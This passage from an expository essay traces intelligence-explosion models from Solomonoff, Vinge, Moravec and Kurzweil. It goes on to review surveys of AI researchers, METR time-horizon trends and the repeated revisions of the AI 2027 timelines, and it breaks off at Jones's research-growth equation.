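|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years | 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.7 years | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 14 months | 87 | 5 months |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 4 days | 870,000 | 1.5 days |

Solomonoff did not believe the last row. He warned that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. He expected at least hundredfold growth in the 11 years, which would be Milestone G.

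He worried about the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. The fall had lasted only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to cut the cost by several more factors of ten, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". By his own figures, computing had to become a thousand times cheaper by 2025 and then another 8,700 times cheaper to reach Milestone G. That is nearly seven factors of ten in total, so his forecast probably relied partly on technologies he could not yet foresee.

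His equations also assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep computing power doubling at a steady pace. Bloom and his colleagues later found that research productivity in the chip industry halved about every ten years, or once for every five doublings of computing power. Dividing the term A·c by x^0.2 accounts for this decline. The community's growth then depends on roughly the 1.67th power of its size instead of the square. Because that power is still above 1, rising difficulty at the rate seen in chips would delay Solomonoff's explosion but not prevent it. With R = 0.1, the infinity comes after about 14.6 years instead of 11.

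Delays in manufacturing are a more serious problem. In the equations, a discovery immediately makes computers cheaper, and the money buys the improved machines at once. With a community of 100, computing power per dollar doubles every two weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build. Growth would have to slow well before that point unless the machines also found much faster ways to manufacture things.

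In a note added after the final corrections, Solomonoff wrote that his estimate of the cost of brain-like hardware at the time might be 3 to 10 times too low. A tenfold error would postpone time zero by about 13 years. But he also thought he had overestimated, by at least as much, the size of machine needed to match the community, so the two errors might cancel out.

He was more concerned about what society would do with the results. He thought a scientific community 100 times as large could produce a century of discoveries in a year, and asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers arriving within twelve months. He hoped the machines could explain each new technology to people, and thought it would be foolish to use a technology that nobody could understand. He also wanted machines to predict the results of social decisions, though he saw that publishing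 a prediction can make it false.

Solomonoff combined the claim about the date with the claim about feedback. The starting date of 2025 comes from the price trend, and the 11 years after it come from the feedback. The date depends on having the software by 2025, which the equations assume.

### Vinge's unknowable future

Vernor Vinge expected a similar break in history but described it without equations. In a 2001 interview quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He reasoned that once a machine equalled human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so the results would be in some sense unknowable. He published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a short piece that his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his first "fling at the Singularity".

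In the *Omni* piece, Vinge wrote that we would "soon" create intelligences greater than our own, but gave no more specific date. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. As an example, he said novelists who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

In 1993, at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge said he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He was also more confident because he saw several possible routes: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. But the first three all depend on better hardware, so they would tend to fail together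 if it stopped improving.

He expected the machines to arrive some time after hardware matched the brain. Writing the software would probably take many false starts, so he thought researchers would need computers substantially more powerful than a brain. This is one reason his range extended to 2030.

Vinge thought progress would speed up once greater intelligence was driving it, and would probably include creating still more intelligent beings in still less time. He argued by analogy. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. The analogy makes a large change plausible but does not give a rate. Sandberg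 points out that Vinge never wrote the equation that would determine whether his process reaches infinity or merely accelerates.

Vinge described the singularity as the point where our old models stop working. This version avoids the objection that nothing physical can be infinite, but it is harder to test. Vinge suggested some signs to look for. As the singularity approached, machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would spread faster. If it was not going to happen, perhaps because single nerve cells compute far more than most people believed, people would be unable to automate the design work that further hardware progress required, and that progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

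Hardware progress did not level off then. This supports Vinge less than it seems to, because chip-makers were also hiring many more researchers, which could have sustained progress without much automation.

Hanson later organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and invited Good, Minsky, Moravec and many others to comment. In the open email debate that followed, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed both parts of Vinge's thesis. Hal Finney, a programmer, asked whether beings more advanced than people would be beyond our understanding, while others disputed how fast the change would come.

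### Each doubling in half the time

In his 1996 article, Eliezer Yudkowsky reduced the feedback to a few lines, which Hutter (2012) quotes in full in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. In his argument, computing speed doubles every two years of work. If AI systems running on these computers do the work, those two years are measured in the time the systems experience. Two years after they match people, their speed doubles, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. The next doublings take six months, three months and so on, and the whole series, including the first doubling, takes four years.

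Hutter calls this Solomonoff's law. Solomonoff had described the first such step, in which the halving time for costs falls from four years to two, and the later ones follow from his equations. But his version needed a budget to buy more researchers, whereas in Yudkowsky's the same researchers think faster. Hutter adds that if the argument is right, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through sudden acceleration instead of the slowdown most people expect.

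The four years depend on upgrading the researchers only after each complete doubling. If they ran on every improvement as soon as they found it, speed s would follow

ds/dt = (ln 2)/2 · s²,

which reaches infinity after about 2.9 years. Either way, the time each round takes has to shrink towards zero, a condition that Ord later made central to his analysis of explosions. Chip design also involves waiting for factories and laboratory tests, which do not speed up just because the designers think faster.

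In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined replacing the modern computers of Intel's engineers with machines from 1998, or with sealed computers from ten years in the future. He doubted that the pace of Moore's law would change in proportion to the speed of the computers. That is a good reason to doubt that faster tools produce equally faster progress, but it applies less directly to his 1996 argument, in which the engineers themselves run on the new chips.

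### Moravec's equations

Hans Moravec tried to put Vinge's idea into equations, and found infinities where he had not expected them. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W, and chose his units to get rid of all constants. There are three cases:

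- If a constant number of people do the research unaided, dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, which is ordinary Moore's law.
- If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V and V = −1/t. Time runs from negative values up to zero, where V becomes infinite.
- If people keep working while computers add to their efforts, dW/dt = 1 + V and V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). This also becomes infinite at zero.

Moravec considered the mixed case the most realistic. Suppose that unaided people double the speed of computers every 18 months. Eleven years before the equation reaches infinity, computers are less than 1 per cent faster than they would be under ordinary Moore's law. Twenty-six months before, they are 58 per cent faster. They don't contribute as much to research as people do until the last 18 months. If the world followed this equation, a forecaster with good data on hardware would have almost no warning and could not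 work out the date from the trend.

Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions, such as an algorithm that halves the work and a circuit that doubles the speed, which together make a machine four times as good. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing stock of knowledge also takes computing power. In the thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, on the mailing list that had debated Vinge's ideas, Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and larger numbers of computers and people would be harder to coordinate. Another member complained that such exercises were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

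Moravec had already tried weaker assumptions. The infinity remained when speed grew with the exponential of the square root of knowledge, and even when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, which would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. It disappeared when speed was proportional to knowledge.

In Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he looked for the exact border. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that a large n means an exponent only just above 1. The equation

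dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at the start,

has the solution

x = (n/(n − t))^n,

which is infinite at t = n. If x starts out doubling every 18 months, an exponent of 2 leads to infinity in 2.2 years, an exponent of 1.1 in 22 years and an exponent of 1.01 in 216 years. Nobody can measure the returns to research well enough to tell 1.1 from 1.01, or either from 1. An equation of this kind can therefore show that an explosion is possible, but it can't reliably say when.

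### Kurzweil's objection to infinity

In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Ray Kurzweil said he found it difficult to justify any exponent above 1. He gave the example of the internet, whose value to each user grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value of a network of n people is then proportional to n log n, rather than to n², as a popular rule had it. If knowledge x grows in the same way, at a rate close to x log x, it becomes a double exponential. Its growth rate itself grows exponentially, so x eventually grows faster than any ordinary exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

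Moravec's 2003 note includes the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), whose solution, x = e^(e^t − 1), grows faster than an exponential but stays finite at every finite time. He also showed that a small change, squaring the factor 1 + log x, makes x infinite at a finite time.

Kurzweil had used a different argument for the double exponential in 2001. He assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to both itself and the resources available for computing, and that those resources grow exponentially regardless of how much is known. Sandberg asks why the resources should not also grow faster as knowledge increases. If they were proportional to knowledge, knowledge would grow in proportion to its own square and would again become infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil's curve avoids this only because he left out the effect of knowledge on resources.

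Kurzweil thought the data might justify a double exponential, and tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information was so unlikely. Economists have often chosen growth equations for a similar reason. Sandberg considers this unwarranted, since an equation can be useful without holding forever.

The choice between the two kinds of curve may also matter less than it seems, because a curve with no singularity can still grow faster for years than one that has one. If both start with a doubling time of 18 months, then in a little under nine years Moravec's curve, which eventually reaches a singularity, grows about 59-fold with an exponent of 1.01. The double exponential grows by a factor of about 2 × 10²³ in the same period, although it never reaches a singularity.

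### Faster or more intelligent?

Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations and Yudkowsky's doublings all describe growth in the amount or speed of computing. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, argued in 2012 that this differs from growth in intelligence. In his terms, a speed explosion is a rapid increase in computing resources, while an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level.

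Hutter imagined a society of simulated people on ever faster computers. If everything in their world speeds up equally, they notice no change, because their clocks speed up with their thoughts. Outsiders would see the society speed up until they could no longer follow it. Recording events and replaying them slowly would help only for a while. A very advanced society might also look like random noise from outside, because efficiently compressed information looks random to anyone who cannot decode it. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither the simulated people nor the outsiders experience one.

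Vinge had made a related distinction in 1993 between "weak" superhumanity, which is human thought at high speed, and "strong" superhumanity, which differs in quality. He asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. Speed alone would probably not enable a dog's mind to produce a theory of physics.

Researchers, unlike the dog, already make discoveries at their normal speed. A thousand years of human thought in one calendar year could transform any science that does not depend on slow experiments, even if no single thought was beyond a person's ability. The effect claim can therefore be true of a speed explosion alone. Solomonoff also doubted that the two kinds of growth would stay separate. In his afterthoughts he argued, without giving measurements, that a machine with n times a person's capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because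 its parts could share everything they knew, while human colleagues have to communicate through speech.

Hutter thought that physics would probably rule out a literal infinity, but that computers were so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would change the world enormously. He also distinguished an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. Outsiders could safely watch an inward explosion, but an outward one would compete with them for resources.

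### Where the three schools conflict

In his 2007 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky stated a strong claim for each of his three schools of writers on the singularity, and the conflict between the schools lies in these strong claims.

| School | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
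| Event horizon | Nobody can predict anything about the future after minds smarter than ours exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, up to the limits of physics | Good, Yudkowsky |

Extending a smooth curve past the arrival of smarter minds conflicts with the explosion, as his example of a forecast for 2099 showed. It also conflicts with the event horizon, because it requires predicting what those minds will achieve.

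The event horizon and the explosion also conflict, because predicting that intelligence will rise rapidly to the limits of physics means predicting what happens after smarter minds exist. Yudkowsky illustrated the event horizon with chess, where anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who can't predict any of the moves can still predict that Deep Blue will win. An explosion is compatible with a weaker version of Vinge's thesis, in which we can foresee some broad results but not how the machines will reach them.

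Solomonoff avoided the conflict between the curve and the explosion by applying the steady trend only until time zero and the feedback only afterwards. Vinge did much the same in 1993, when he used the hardware trend to set a date and expected the runaway to follow. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by 2029, but he kept extending the same curve of computing prices to 2045 to date the singularity. He could answer that the shrinking doubling time on his curve already includes the help computers give their designers. But he drew the curve from a century in which people did nearly all of the research, so it cannot show how fast progress would be once machines did it.

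## How are forecasts made, and how well have they done?

By 2012 people had published enough predicted dates for the arrival of machine intelligence that researchers could study the predictions themselves. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the online literature on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Armstrong and colleagues found that 95 of these contained a timeline and reduced each timeline to a single year.

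Over a third of the 95 forecasters chose a date between 15 and 25 years ahead. The pattern was the same among experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed. Experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Armstrong and colleagues also tested the popular suspicion that people predict machine intelligence will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no evidence for it.

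Many people have predicted machine intelligence in twenty years, perhaps because that is soon enough to interest readers but too far away to be checked soon. This clustering does not prove any single forecast wrong, but forecasts of "twenty years" made in 1960, 1980 and 2000 cannot all have been right.

Armstrong and colleagues had expected experts to be bad at predicting AI, because earlier research had found that people judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting general machine intelligence may never get the feedback that a weather forecaster gets every day. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished grind, which is progress through hard work and resources, from insight, which takes a new idea. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, but nobody has a good way to predict when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis.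 Most forecasts based on Moore's law assume that AI needs only grind.

They advised breaking the problem into parts and building an explicit model. Cotra later did this, and although a single bad input still greatly distorted the date her model predicted, critics could at least find that input because the model was explicit.

Muehlhauser doubted that the collection could show what experts in general had believed. He sorted 65 individual forecasts from it and found that 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three sources account for 46 of the 65 forecasts, or about 70 per cent. (Muehlhauser gives the number of other forecasts as 29, which would make 75 in all, so he probably meant 19.)

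The people who searched for forecasts also had ties to people whose forecasts they found. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. Kruel's interviewees were varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, but Muehlhauser thought that searchers with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. The clustering in this collection is therefore only weak evidence about the field.

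### Surveys of researchers

A survey can avoid this problem by asking everyone in a defined group the same question. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts on this subject between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005. In 2006 the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent said more than 50 years and another 41 per cent said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence were far more optimistic. Their median estimate for when machines would do Nobel-level research was 2045.

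Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted a broader sample for the survey they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median estimate of when there would be an even chance of such a machine was 2040. The mean estimate was 2081, because respondents could name any year up to 5000 and a few chose very distant ones.

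The sample was lopsided, with 72 of the 170 replies coming from people who had attended conferences on general AI. Their median forecast was 2040. Only 29 of the hundred most-cited AI authors replied, and their median forecast was 2050.

The research group AI Impacts has since run the largest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, from 2023. The 2,778 researchers who answered were 15 per cent of those invited, and all had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. Each respondent matched three probabilities with three years. The surveyors fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

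| Survey | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI conference, 2009 | 21 | Nobel-level research | 2045 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | Match human intelligence | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
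| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 2042 |

AI Impacts set a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom, since "every task" includes the hardest ones and a machine also has to be cheaper than a person. Researchers therefore did not necessarily become more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016. The last four rows are easier to compare because they use the same definition. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. The two latest averages, 24 and 18 years ahead, are both in the range that Armstrong and colleagues had found to be popular.

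The fourth survey came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The surveyors think the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample.

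### How wording moves the date

In each of its surveys, AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. These respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098.

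An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ so much. The people asked about occupations first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties. They may also have been thinking of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

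The answers about single tasks are also inconsistent. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to solve long-standing problems in mathematics in 27 years, or by 2050, but gave them an even chance of doing everything by 2047.

A smaller difference in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years in which they expected the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The others were given fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the chance for each. The first group's answers put the 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The surveyors do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

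Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many rough guesses can still be useful. Wording cannot easily explain why the forecast fell from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, because the questions stayed the same. Even the version of the question that produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined answers of 2022. These surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers changed their minds than of when the machines will arrive.

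### What researchers think of the explosion

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely an argument much like Good's was to be broadly correct. The argument holds that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within five years this loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. The median answer was "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

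Other respondents gave probabilities for what would follow once machines could do every task. The median chance of explosive technological progress was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty, again in all three surveys. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the medians in 2023 were 10 and 60 per cent. Müller and Bostrom had found similar medians for superintelligence, 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Among the most-cited authors they surveyed, the thirty-year median was only 50 per cent.

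Between 2016 and 2023, researchers brought forward the date they expected the machines to arrive by 14 years, but didn't change their view of how the machines would affect progress. As a group, they appear to treat these as separate questions, as Chalmers did. However, only 200 to 400 people answered each of these questions, and a median near 50 per cent would also be expected if respondents had no idea.

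The 2023 respondents did see technology as a cause of progress in AI. Surveyors asked them how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, but their estimates for data, funding, algorithms and researchers' effort were fairly close.

### The length of tasks

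Surveys collect opinions, whereas the most influential forecasts of 2026 extend a measurement. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones, so METR fits a curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

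where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, and METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work and not how long the model runs.

The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days among models released since 2024. A forecaster who knows what horizon would be enough can count the doublings still needed and calculate the wait, as Moravec did for hardware.

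Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 31 times as long, or about five doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, models would reach a one-month horizon in early 2027. If each takes 196 days, they would reach it in the middle of 2028. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a fifth. At the faster rate, a correction of that size moves the date by only a month, while switching to the slower rate moves it by more than a year.

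The measurement is also limited by the length of the available tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest ones, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any in the set, and there is little data to constrain the estimate. In May 2026, METR reported "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend has become hardest to check at its most recent and highest values.

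Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. Forecasters often use the 80 per cent horizon instead, which is much shorter. In April 2026 the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours, although Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast to use this trend is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems automate programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. Scott Alexander, one of its authors, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, though his median was already 2028. The other authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested treating the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. Many readers took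 the title as the authors' central prediction.

At the end of 2025 the authors replaced their model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI systems before then. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. In February 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though most of the events they had described were on schedule.

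Forecasters are not the best judges of their own work. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade a set of Kurzweil's old predictions. The predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own grades for them were very inaccurate. In this case, the authors at least graded themselves as too optimistic.

They soon changed direction again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when AI would reach the level of an "automated coder", at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. He had cut his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

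Going from 1.5 hours to three years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year saves another 6 months, which puts the date in the second half of 2029. Kokotajlo's median is more than a year earlier because he also assumes that AI systems will speed up their own development.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and forecasters disagree about whether the doubling time will shrink. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5, and they estimate how long that gain takes to double. Successive doublings would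 make the programmers 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. This speed-up is closer to the event they want to predict, but it is hard to observe and has to be estimated.

METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. This estimate led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to move their dates again in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they concluded that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now thought that, unless someone deliberately slowed the work, 2027 would probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

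| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because their milestones differ, and a superhuman researcher is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but such large shifts in both directions within a year suggest that any one of these dates is uncertain by several years. The November update also relies on a rough estimate for one company, and its authors warned that they had written it quickly and might have made modelling errors.

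In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to METR's report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks the new dates moved in the right direction but some people overreacted. He also says forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, since the AI companies had already been reporting faster progress.

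### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, together with members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it would arrive by then, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047.

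The panel also made forecasts that can be checked sooner. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest 80 per cent horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's rate since 2019 but much slower than its rate since 2024. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass 6 hours by the end of the year. The experts expected an 8-hour horizon by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

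Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread because they are forecasts of what the panel itself will say. One question included a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. According to a discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after a critic objected. The corrected report says that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose that scenario as the closest match. This is different from a 23 per cent chance that the scenario will happen, because a forecaster could be certain that it won't and still answer 23 per cent if she expects that share of her colleagues to think it has.

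Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, uses lists of tests instead of a panel's opinion to decide whether general AI has arrived. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a version of Turing's test, score 90 per cent on Winograd puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In July 2026 the forecast date was August 2028. The requirements for the "first general AI system" include a two-hour Turing test with images and sound and the assembly of a model car by a robot. The forecast date for that system was October 2032. Tests like these make a question easier to settle, but language models had roughly reached the Winograd score by 2019, so the date for weakly general AI may depend on when someone tests one system on the entire list.

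*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for RAND that language models drafted and people checked. It found that the predicted dates for artificial general intelligence had moved earlier in surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computing power. Sarma and colleagues argue that agreement across independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods are less independent than that implies, because the same forecasters read the same METR charts and each other's forecasts. Several of them revised their dates in November 2026 in response to a single report.

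### Too soon, then too late

Most early forecasts of general machine intelligence set dates that were too early. Good forecast it by 1978, Simon in 1960 forecast it within twenty years, and Vinge in 1993 forecast it within thirty, and all three dates passed without it. These forecasts failed, but the record can so far show errors in only one direction. Until such a machine exists, any forecast whose date has passed was too early, and no forecast can have been too late. A forecast made in 1960 for the year 2100 would not yet be refuted, but that would not show it to be more accurate.

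Recent forecasts about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, can be too high or too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems in June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent, but the best score was 50.3 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies reported that their systems had reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasts for the year 2025 itself were more accurate, although they covered only one year.

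An accurate benchmark forecast tells us little about the forecaster's date for general machine intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the events of 2025 about equally well, and the small advantage of the second group was not statistically significant. In the terms of probability theory,

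new odds = old odds × (chance of the results if the first view is true / chance of the results if the second is true).

If both views predicted the results equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds between them stay where they were.

Forecasters often agree about the scores AI models will reach on tests but disagree about what follows from high scores. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, had a median date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that timelines are several decades long. They could watch a model reach the score they both expected and still disagree about whether it could run a research project. Companies also train their models to do well on the tests that people watch, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models approach the maximum score.

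Smooth progress on average can also hide jumps in particular abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A general machine needs all the important abilities, so its arrival depends on whichever comes last, and an average score cannot show when that will be.

Researchers may not agree on whether a forecast of AGI has come true, even after AGI arrives. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It described AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those polled, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, so they would count a forecast of 2026 as correct. More than half thought that reaching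 it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was too small to represent the field.

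## Can AI that does AI research sustain an explosion?

Many forecasts made in 2026, including Kokotajlo's, assume that AI systems will speed up their own development. Good made a similar assumption in 1965 without saying how strong the effect would be. Researchers now write the assumption as an equation from the economics of growth and have begun to estimate its terms.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

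In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research produces technology. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because people repeat each other's work and large teams are hard to coordinate. The exponent β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they raise it by the same absolute amount, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.

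For any β above 0, growth slows down unless the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number grows at a steady rate, technology eventually does too, and

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of researchers.

The ratio λ/β therefore measures the returns to research.

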